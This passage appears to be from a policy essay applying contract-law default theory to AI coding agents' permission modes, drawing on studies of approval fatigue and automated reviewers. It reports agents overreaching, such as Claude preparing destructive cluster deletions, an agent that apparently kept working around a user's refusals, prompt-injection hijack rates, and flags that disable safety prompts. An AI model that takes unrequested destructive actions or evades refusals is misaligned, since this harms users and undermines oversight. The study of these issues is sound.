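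The old default was also hard to ignore, since it involved what Anthropic called "a lot of clicking". Auto mode gives far fewer reminders. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode, terminal users see one notice at the top, and VS Code users see a card that stays until they dismiss it. After that, the main reminders are a label in the status bar and an occasional block.

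A user can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab once, but this changes only the current session. Starting every session in Manual mode takes somewhat more effort, because a terminal user has to edit a settings file. If she relies on the shortcut instead, she has to remember it every time she starts work. People who change jobs have the same problem with auto-escalation, because a new employer starts them again at the lowest saving rate.

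There seems to be no published figure for how many users have left auto mode since August 2026. Anthropic could usefully calculate the share of people who first encountered auto mode as the default and later saved a different setting. The number of people now in Manual mode would not be enough, because some had saved that mode before the change and some work for companies that chose it for them.

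For about six weeks, auto mode was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans but optional for Enterprise customers. Anthropic could learn more by comparing the share of users in each group who worked in auto mode during that time, much as Choi and colleagues compared employees hired before and after a change in the default. Randomly assigning new users to a default would be better still, because Enterprise customers differ from the others in more than their default.

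Until such figures appear, there are good reasons to expect that people will keep auto mode as the default more often than they kept manual approval. Auto mode interrupts them less, and it looks like a recommendation from the company that built it.

### Defaults that users can't look up

People can't decide whether to change a default if they don't know what it is. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies disclose about the controls in their AI products. In October 2026 the researchers collected the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. They listed every documented control that lets someone stop or limit a use of data or an AI behaviour, for a total of 788 settings and actions.

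Only 40% of these had a documented default state. For the other 60%, a reader could learn that a control existed, but not whether it was already on. Among opt-outs that a user makes by sending the company a request, only 19% had a documented default.

The audit covers many kinds of privacy controls, including settings for advertising, data retention and human review of conversations, and only some concern an agent's autonomy. It also examines documentation, not the products themselves. Users can usually see on a settings page whether a switch is on, even if no help page mentions it. Kochar and colleagues used a language model to find the documents, then checked each page by hand. They may have missed pages that require a login or a business contract, and controls that companies offer only outside the United States.

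Even so, the finding fits Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's account closely. When a company doesn't document a default, users have to do more work to become informed, but changing the setting is no harder. Some users will then keep a setting they would have rejected, and others will change one that already suited them. Even a careful person may switch a control called "data sharing" the wrong way if the label is unclear. Documenting a default takes one sentence, so it is one of the easiest ways to reduce both kinds of mistake.

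### What stickiness does to a penalty default

A penalty default works only on people who know about it. Someone who never learns of the rule bears the penalty and reveals nothing, and the assistant may draw the wrong conclusion from her silence.

In the example with 100 users, ten had irreplaceable files, and the default of ordinary handling gave those ten a reason to speak up. If all ten do, the assistant can safely treat the other 90 as ordinary. If only five do, 95 users remain silent, and about one in 19 of them has irreplaceable files, but the assistant can't tell which ones. It will also be overconfident if it assumes that anyone with valuable files would have mentioned them.

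The pension plan that put 3% of pay into a money market fund shows how this can happen. The company presumably didn't mean its default as a penalty, but hardly anyone had chosen that combination freely, and it cost people part of their employer's match. They had good reason to change it, but most didn't, at least at first, so their employer learned nothing about how much they wanted to save.

The problem gets worse when people read a default as advice. Those who need to speak may keep a penalty default because they assume an expert chose it for them. Korobkin's students even came to prefer whichever term was the default. He concludes that penalty defaults are less desirable, and majoritarian defaults more desirable, than economists had thought. He also favours "non-enforcement" defaults, which work like the rule on missing quantities.

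An assistant that stops to ask when its instructions leave an important gap follows a similar rule. The question is hard to overlook, and it comes with no default answer that the user might mistake for advice.

Users who left Claude Code's old default mostly revealed how they felt about its prompts. When a user clicks "don't ask again", Anthropic learns that she was tired of being asked about a command, but the click gives the agent no information about which branches she considers old or whether her colleagues still need them.

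## Do approval prompts protect the people who use them?

An ask-first default protects people only if they stop the actions they don't want. The 70/30 example assumed that cautious users always do, so they lost nothing as long as the assistant asked first. If they stop only some of the damage, and nobody ever changes a setting, prompts must stop more than about 23% of the damage to cautious users for ask-first to be better than unreviewed initiative. (The majority's interruptions average 1.4 units per user, and the damage would average 6 units if nothing stopped it.) Recent studies have found that people stop shares both well below and well above 23%, depending on what the prompts ask.

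### One dangerous command among routine ones

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

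Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this approval fatigue as users no longer paying close attention to what they repeatedly approve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a limited budget. If a hypothetical safety program refers five actions a day to a person, the person reads each request carefully. If it refers five hundred, by the three-hundredth the person is likely to approve a malicious action along with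 the harmless ones. Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts would help, but people who rejected only about one in six would still fall short of the 23% that the 70/30 example requires. The decline may also be partly due to which testers reached 50 prompts, since some of them may have been clicking quickly from the start.

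The comparison calls for some caution. Anthropic was testing a default that it was about to adopt and had a commercial reason to want. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been the easiest kind for its classifier to catch, and the original classifier had missed 17% of real overeager actions. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each stopped.

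In March, Anthropic itself had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August result is consistent with this, because it concerns how people typically treat prompts, not how well a careful person could do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What a high approval rate means

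Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click by reflex. In March it reported 93%. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would approve too. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from OpenAI employees' sessions.

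How users respond to plans is more revealing. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that many users read them. It doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger. A user can compare a plan with what she had in mind, and may reject it because she wants a single step changed.

Users can often learn much less from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, typically to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports involved both.) For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt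 carefully can't tell whether her files are safe.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

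Auto mode was optional at the time, and the users who chose it may have had different habits or done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The comparison supports the same conclusion as the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence.

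### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI built its automated reviewer partly because it worried that people who are tired or lack expertise approve commands without understanding them. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions.

These tests had no human comparison group, so they don't show how many of the same actions a person would have stopped. The 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved, and some of those users may not have read them. If the reviewer agreed with people who were clicking by reflex, it would be convenient but not necessarily safe. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent that deliberately hid its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not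 check.

In a further test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer, 5.83% succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the same model ran with full access and no reviewer, so the reviewer stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode had fewer successful attacks to prevent, since only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the comparison between companies may no longer hold.

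### Supervising an assistant for a day

Most people who use an office assistant will never see a shell command, so Yan studied 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through an imaginary day of email, errands and travel. Every assistant proposed the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

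Some participants approved or denied each action. For others, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed ten to the participant. The rest wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review, with some actions passed to the user | User-written rules |
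|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so participants didn't block overreach simply by refusing everything.

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because most of their rules postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking anything needed that day, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

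Some rule-writers also approved the kinds of actions they had ruled out minutes earlier. Before the day began, participants had said how an assistant should handle eight similar situations. When the rule-writers later saw a prompt for an overreaching action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have found the specific case more reasonable than the general one, or they may have clicked "Allow" without considering it.

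At the prompt, rule-writers approved 67% of overreach, while people who were prompted for every action approved only 40%. Part of the gap probably arises because rule-writers who strongly opposed an action, such as reading their messages, could set it to "never", and those refusals didn't count as decisions at a prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because rule-writers blocked less overreach even when their automatic blocks are included. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't test this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

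The results for automated review also show how referring flagged actions to a person can fail. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three necessary ones, but participants then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, and a person can reasonably accept help she didn't ask for. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, people who had to approve each action by hand blocked 68% of the overreach. By contrast, a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command has almost certainly made a mistake.

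The sample was small, and participants were only partly assigned to groups at random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. Of the 94 people originally assigned at random, only 16 wrote rules. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. After a correction for multiple comparisons, chance could explain the difference between the rule-writers and the people with automated review.

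### Why people blocked 14% in one study and 60% in the other

Anthropic's testers had to recognise that a command was dangerous, whereas Yan's participants mostly had to decide whether they wanted something, such as travel insurance for $12. That decision takes no technical knowledge, and the person answering knows their own preferences better than anyone else does.

The descriptions differed too. Yan described every action in everyday language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. The technical name appeared only if the participant opened a small information panel. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient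 is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a bare prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
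| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The most informative prompt more than halved unsafe approvals, but people took twice as long to answer it as the short one and refused slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Hossain and colleagues can't be sure that arranging the information around the consequence helped further, since their estimate of its effect ranges from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. A developer that adopted such prompts would have to show far fewer of them, or the extra reading time would be more than users would tolerate.

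People also look harder when they expect to find something. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A browser game gives some idea of how much this expectation matters, because its players judged coding commands, as the testers did, but knew that some were threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from the game. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

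So people can often recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. But the game's players volunteered and saw different commands from the testers, so vigilance may not explain all of the gap between 66% and 13.6%. Players also wrongly blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than 20% of safe commands.

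Even alert players often made mistakes when a familiar name hid what a command did. They missed about 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 65% approved "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, directly above the prompt, showed the script's contents, but most players apparently didn't read it or didn't understand it.

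Finally, the two studies differed in whose affairs were at risk. The testers supervised work in somebody else's environment. Yan's participants read about "your" private messages and "your" bank transactions, which may have made them more protective, although the messages and money were imaginary. Neither study shows how people behave when they could lose their own work. A programmer with a real database to protect might be more careful than the testers, or less careful if she had a deadline.

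### When programmers look more closely

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default.

How carefully people check a request depends heavily on what it would let the agent do. About 77% of respondents check more carefully when a request would write or delete something or give the agent greater privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost a third are more careful at work than on personal projects. A third admitted that they had become less careful with time and familiarity. Interviewees also blamed the number of requests and deadline pressure. One complained that having to click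 something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

These are self-reports from volunteers who may have unusually strong views on the subject, and people aren't good judges of their own vigilance. In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed an agent's code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

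An obvious failure by the agent made participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and reviewing code isn't the same as answering an approval prompt. Still, a user who has just had a bad experience with an agent may review carefully that afternoon and return to their usual level of care by the next day.

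The request to delete old branches from the server should attract attention because it is a deletion and the user may not have expected it. But the usual Git command for this begins with "git push", which programmers run many times a day to upload their work, so a user who skims might approve it without reaching the word "delete". Users who check only the command's name, as some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do, would see only the least informative part.

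### Questions that people answer well

People seem to answer best when a question is about what they want, describes the consequence in ordinary words and comes up rarely enough for them to read it. They do much worse at judging whether an unfamiliar command is safe. A model can check commands repeatedly without fatigue, but it can't determine which branches a particular team still needs.

In the branch case, the agent would therefore use a good prompt to ask the user whether she meant the server too, and to tell her that it is about to delete 14 branches there, three of them with unmerged work. She could answer without understanding the command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether and how an action can be undone, since practitioners judge recoverable deletions very differently from permanent changes.

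Users may also need more options than approving or refusing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was complying with the refusals or had found a way around them. A user who refuses to let an agent delete branches from the server might mean that it has picked the wrong branches, or that it should leave the server alone. Letting her say which would make her refusal much more useful to the agent.

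The wording of a question can also influence the answer, even among experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If an agent asks which branches to delete and recommends deleting all 14, the user's "yes" may reflect the recommendation more than what she wants. When only the user can know the answer, the agent should list the options without recommending one.

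## How hard should it be to give an agent more autonomy?

A user who is tired of approval prompts will look for a way to turn them off. The developer can let her do it with one keystroke, make her read a warning first, or leave the decision to her employer. Contract law also specifies what people must do to replace a default with their own term. Ayres (2012) calls these requirements altering rules in *Regulating Opt-Out*.

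In American sales law, for example, a merchant's goods normally come with an implied promise that they are fit for ordinary use. A seller can exclude the promise with a clause that mentions "merchantability", or by selling the goods "with all faults". Ayres thinks lawmakers should usually make a default as easy as possible to change. But a more demanding procedure can stop people from changing a default by mistake. It can also discourage a change that lawmakers dislike but don't want to forbid.

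### Preventing mistakes

Ayres takes many of his examples from software. In 2012, Windows asked people to confirm before it moved a file to the Recycle Bin, where they could easily get it back. It didn't ask before saving changes over an old version of a file, even though the old version was then lost for good.

To decide whether a confirmation is worthwhile, Ayres compares people who mistakenly leave a default with people who mistakenly keep it. A more demanding procedure may shrink the first group and enlarge the second, and it makes more work for everyone who still leaves the default.

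His model applies to the 70/30 example. Suppose 100 users start with ask-first. Seventy lose 2 units each if they keep it, and thirty lose 20 units each if they leave it. If they can switch with a keyboard shortcut that takes 0.1 units of effort, five of the seventy keep ask-first by mistake and ten of the thirty leave it by mistake. The total loss is 217.5 units, and the ten who leave by mistake account for 200 of them.

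Now suppose that leaving the default requires reading a warning, which takes 1 unit of effort, and that 20 of the 70 users stay with the default as a result. If the warning reduces the mistaken departures from ten to four, the total loss falls to 174. If it reduces them only to eight, the total loss rises to 258. The warning lowers the total loss only if it prevents at least four of the ten mistakes.

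A warning that people click through is therefore worse than none. Ayres gives the example of a borrower who has to initial a mortgage in fifty places and rushes to finish. He takes a remedy from Microsoft's design guidelines, which advised programmers to make confirmations "require thought". The US Army's travel-planning website went further by requiring soldiers to read about the risks of their destination. If they clicked too soon, it showed the message "You've been caught speeding" and made them wait.

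Ayres also suggests making people pass a short test. Before a user lets an agent run every Python command, it could ask her whether such a command can delete files outside her project. This would help prevent the uninformed opting out that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe. But the test has to be one that people can't pass without understanding the question. Ayres found that students could pass the US government's online test for new borrowers by answering "true" or "all of the above" to everything.

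Making mistakes easy to undo may be better still. If backups cut the cautious users' loss from 20 units to 5, the total loss with the shortcut is 67.5. With the warning, it would be 90 even if the warning prevented every mistaken departure from the default.

### How users loosen Claude Code's settings

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, terminal users had to start Claude Code with a special flag before they could select it. Switching is much easier now. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user in Manual mode can reach auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab a few times, with no confirmation. When Claude asks to run a shell command, the prompt usually also includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". People who had saved another starting mode get a one-time question that takes a single answer.

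All of these procedures take little effort, which makes sense if most people who switch are right to do so. The offer inside the approval prompt is the most questionable, because it reaches the user when an interruption has just annoyed her. With a single keystroke, she can approve one command and stop reviewing the rest of the session's commands.

Turning off the checks altogether takes more work. A terminal user normally does it by starting Claude Code with a flag called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and she can't switch to this mode during a session unless she enabled it at the start. The first time, she must accept responsibility in a dialog for whatever happens without the checks, or the program closes. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also won't start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox.

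Users have to type the word "dangerously" to use the flag, which is a good example of a procedure that requires thought. But a user can save the flag in a script and never see it again, and Claude Code remembers that she accepted the warning. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started without permission prompts, so the name can't have deterred many people who wanted this mode. Some of them may have been working in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate.

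Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. She can turn off that prompt too, by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS before she starts the program. Ayres would call this a password altering rule, because the wording is so unusual that nobody could use it by accident. Setting the variable shows that the user found the instruction but not that she understood it, since she may have copied the line from a forum.

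Ayres points out that an altering rule also determines whose consent is needed. Some American states let one party to a phone call agree to a recording, while others require everyone on the call to agree. In Claude Code, administrators can remove auto mode or the mode without checks for everyone in a company, and employees then cannot restore it. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if it would start sessions in either mode, because otherwise one contributor to a shared project could loosen the settings of everyone who opened it.

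Auto mode also ignores some permissions the user has given, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Courts do something similar with contract terms that go too far. If an employer bars a former worker from competing for five years and the law permits three, some courts enforce the ban for three years. Others don't enforce it at all, which gives employers a reason not to ask for too much. Like the second group of courts, Claude Code drops the whole rule instead of narrowing it to harmless commands, but the user loses little, because the classifier still approves most of what she wants to run.

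However, these rules take effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who returns to Manual mode to be more careful may therefore find that Python commands run without review. Since such rules are common, it would help if Claude Code listed a user's broad rules whenever she switched to Manual mode.

### Which words count as permission?

A user can also give an agent more freedom by what she tells it, and the agent or its reviewer then has to decide how much she allowed. In the March test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, mostly because it accepted a vague remark as consent. In other cases, it wrongly treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

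The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

Contract lawyers ask what wording is enough to override a default. Ayres notes that unclear wording can lead a judge to misread what the parties agreed, or leave a party not understanding what she is agreeing to. The classifier makes the judge's mistake when it treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. A user makes the party's mistake when she tells Claude to force-push without knowing that this can erase a colleague's work.

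Courts often make matters worse by not saying which words would work. In a 1921 case about a house with the wrong brand of pipe, Judge Cardozo wrote that the parties could have made payment depend on perfect work by "apt and certain words", but he gave no example. Ayres had the same trouble at a Thai restaurant. He told the server that very spicy food was all he cared about, received something moderately spicy, and couldn't get the server to tell him what he should have said. (He later had more luck with the Thai phrase "phet maak".)

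Ayres proposes that when a court rules against someone, it should normally publish wording that would have produced the opposite result. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it usually gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the user has to know or look up that she must describe the exact action. In the branch case, a better message would tell her that she can allow the deletion by naming the branches.

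Anthropic requires the user to name the specific branch, which is what Ayres calls a clarity-requiring altering rule. The requirement that a power of attorney mention gifts expressly is similar. Such a requirement makes sense mainly for destructive actions. If a user also had to name each file before Claude could edit it, "fix the failing tests" would not authorise any edits.

But a stricter standard wouldn't necessarily have prevented the misses. In March the classifier's instructions were already strict enough to rule out treating "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion, but the model didn't always apply them. For the few actions that matter most, it may be safer to have an ordinary program check for a fixed form of words, just as people have to type a project's name on some websites before deleting it. Such a check leaves no room for interpreting other words as consent.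 But it can't detect whether the user has read what she typed, so it works only if she rarely has to do it.

### Discouraging a change without forbidding it

Ayres also supports a demanding procedure when a change would benefit the person making it but harm others, even if that person knows exactly what they want. A lawmaker could forbid such a change, but some people may have a very good reason for it. Ayres suggests making the change just hard enough that only those people will make it. He calls the result a sticky default, although a default can also be sticky for reasons unrelated to the procedure.

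In one example, 100 pairs of people all want to replace a default term. Eighty pairs would each gain $5 from the change, and the other 20 would each gain $100. Each change also harms outsiders by $20 or $25. The lawmaker can set the cost of making the change.

| Cost of changing the default | Pairs that change it | Net gain if each change does $20 of harm | Net gain if each change does $25 of harm |
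|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $400 | −$100 |
| $5.01 | 20 | $1,499.80 | $1,399.80 |
| $100.01 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When the procedure for changing the default costs $5.01, pairs that gain little keep the default and pairs that gain a lot still change it. This works better than free choice or a ban, although the 20 pairs that change it waste about $100 in total on the procedure. A tax equal to the harm would sort people equally well without the waste, but courts can't impose taxes, and neither can most software developers.

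Deleting branches from a shared server fits the example fairly well, because the user gets a tidier server while her colleagues bear much of the risk. If she has to list the branches she wants deleted, she will probably do so only when the clutter is slowing her down, and not just to tidy up.

Making it harder to give an agent more autonomy fails as a safeguard when the people it should deter are willing to make the effort. Ayres warns that people who overestimate the benefits of a change may be the least deterred by the effort it requires. A programmer who is sure that nothing will go wrong will happily spend ten minutes disabling every check. Burying a setting in a menu mostly keeps out beginners, and a reckless expert will still find it. A procedure that makes the user look at what she could lose is more likely to deter the right people than a tedious one.

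### Whose autonomy?

Dagan and Heller (2025), in *The Autonomy Default Paradigm in Contract Law*, offer another way to decide how hard a default should be to change. They think a default is justified if it supports people's autonomy, meaning their self-determination. Empowering defaults help people carry out their plans, while safeguarding defaults protect people from harm their own agreements could cause them.

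When two experienced businesses just want to make money, the empowering default is usually the one most such businesses would choose, and Dagan and Heller want it to be easy to change. When ordinary people take a job or buy a home, Dagan and Heller would accept some inefficiency in exchange for a default that protects the consumer or homeowner.

Safeguarding defaults keep a person's choices today from restricting her too much later. They also protect people who become vulnerable partway through a contract, for instance because they have done their part and are waiting for the other side. *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law*, a shorter account of the theory, explains that easy opt-outs do little harm to autonomy when a default follows what commercial parties want. Safeguarding defaults need stricter altering rules, because otherwise people could sign away their protection without noticing.

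"Autonomy" here means the person's, not the software's. An agent's freedom to act without asking has no value of its own in this theory. It can increase the user's autonomy by giving her time for work she cares about, or reduce it by settling matters she wanted to decide herself. Sunstein similarly argues in *Autonomy by Default* that defaults increase autonomy when they free people to concentrate on their most pressing concerns, and compromise it when they take away people's rights or interests without their explicit consent.

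By this reasoning, it should be easy for a user to let an agent run tests or choose a file name without asking, because these decisions take up her attention and rarely affect anything she values. It should be harder to let an agent publish her messages, spend her savings or delete work she can't restore.

Concern for a person's later self also suggests that lasting permissions should take more effort to give than one-time ones. A user in a hurry on Monday may give a permission that applies months later to a project she hasn't yet thought of. Claude Code partly follows this principle, since an approval in conversation normally covers only one action. But her acceptance of the warning about skipping permissions stays saved until she removes it from a settings file. An expiry date would give her a chance to reconsider with little inconvenience.

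Some people will object that a difficult procedure itself limits the user's freedom. Dagan and Heller answer that contracts both extend and restrict self-determination, so the law has to consider both effects. Their answer seems right for a choice that is hard to reverse, but much less convincing for a setting that a user can switch back in a second, before the agent has done any damage.

### How banks undid a protective default

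A protective default can also fail because a company helps people opt out. When a bank customer tries to spend more than she has in her account, the bank can refuse the payment, or cover it and charge a fee. Under a US rule that took effect in 2010, banks can't charge this fee on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit-card purchases unless the customer has opted into overdraft coverage. Regulators hoped the default would be as sticky as automatic pension enrolment.

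The banks moved many customers off the default. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, finds that a firm can undermine every mechanism that normally makes people keep a default. For example, the firm can make leaving effortless if effort is what keeps people there, or advise them to leave if they take the default as advice. In a blog post summarising the article (*When Nudges Fail*, Credit Slips, 2013), Willis adds that the banks made keeping the default more burdensome than leaving it.

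The customers who opted in did not necessarily benefit. Customers who frequently overdraw pay the most in fees, so banks had the most to gain from persuading them to opt in, even though the default was supposed to protect them. Employers and pension companies, by contrast, generally benefit when workers join a pension plan, so they have little reason to discourage them.

Willis identifies four conditions under which a protective default is likely to fail: a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers aren't sure what they want. Developers of AI agents have access to users because they design the screens users see. The choice between modes is confusing, and many users don't know how much autonomy they want. It is less clear whether developers oppose an ask-first default, but they have reasons to prefer something else.

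Claude Code's one-time question is mild compared with what the banks did, because a user who declines can keep her setting. Still, ask-first is tiring to keep because the assistant keeps asking for permission, and a developer can include the opt-out in every prompt. If a regulator made ask-first the legal default but left the opt-out to developers, most users might opt out within a month.

Willis considers ways to strengthen such defaults. The law could require people to spend some time in the default before they leave, send them to an independent intermediary, or forbid firms from treating those who stay any worse. For an agent, a company's administrator could be the intermediary. But Willis doubts these measures would be enough. Constitutional protection for commercial speech limits how far American regulators can control a firm's persuasion, and an opt-out procedure strict enough to work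 would remove much of the free choice that makes defaults attractive. She concludes that where firms have the motive and the means to move people out of the default, governments need to regulate the product itself. A weak default may even make things worse by making the problem look solved.

### What developers gain and what they risk

An AI developer's conflict of interest with its customers is weaker than a bank's. A bank earns an overdraft fee because the customer has run out of money, whereas a developer gains nothing when its agent deletes the wrong code branch. The developer gains when the agent does more work, and most of that work is useful to the person paying for it.

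The developer still has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from autonomy in every session, while the user and her colleagues bear most of the damage when something goes wrong. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long tasks running for hours. Customers who pay per token then spend more. On a fixed-price subscription, extra work uses more of the developer's computing power, but customers who get more done are more likely to stay or move to a more expensive plan. An agent that interrupts people also looks slower than a competitor's that doesn't, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

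Reputation limits this somewhat. Large customers can turn a feature off for the whole company, and one widely reported disaster could make many do so. This probably helps explain why Anthropic paid for tests of its classifier before making auto mode the default. In one test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

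Auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's own staff, so the company bears some of the risk. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

But reputation works best against failures that people can see and blame on the product. If an agent occasionally deletes a file that nobody misses for a year, its developer won't lose a customer over it. Administrators don't always restrict autonomy, either. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

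Legal liability could fill part of this gap, but its reach is uncertain. The dialog in which Claude Code's users accept responsibility for unchecked actions may help Anthropic if one of them sues. But companies can't always avoid responsibility for their software, and Air Canada failed when it tried to blame its chatbot. In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable when a defect destroys a consumer's data, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive wouldn't help the user with the old branches, because it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.

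### When nobody should be able to change the rule

Ayres accepts the two usual justifications for an immutable rule, which are to protect people outside the agreement and to protect people inside it who can't protect themselves. He prefers a sticky default when users' reasons for departing from the rule differ a great deal, because an immutable rule also stops those with a good reason. A rule should therefore be immutable when hardly anyone has a good enough reason to break it, or when no procedure can separate the people who do from the rest.

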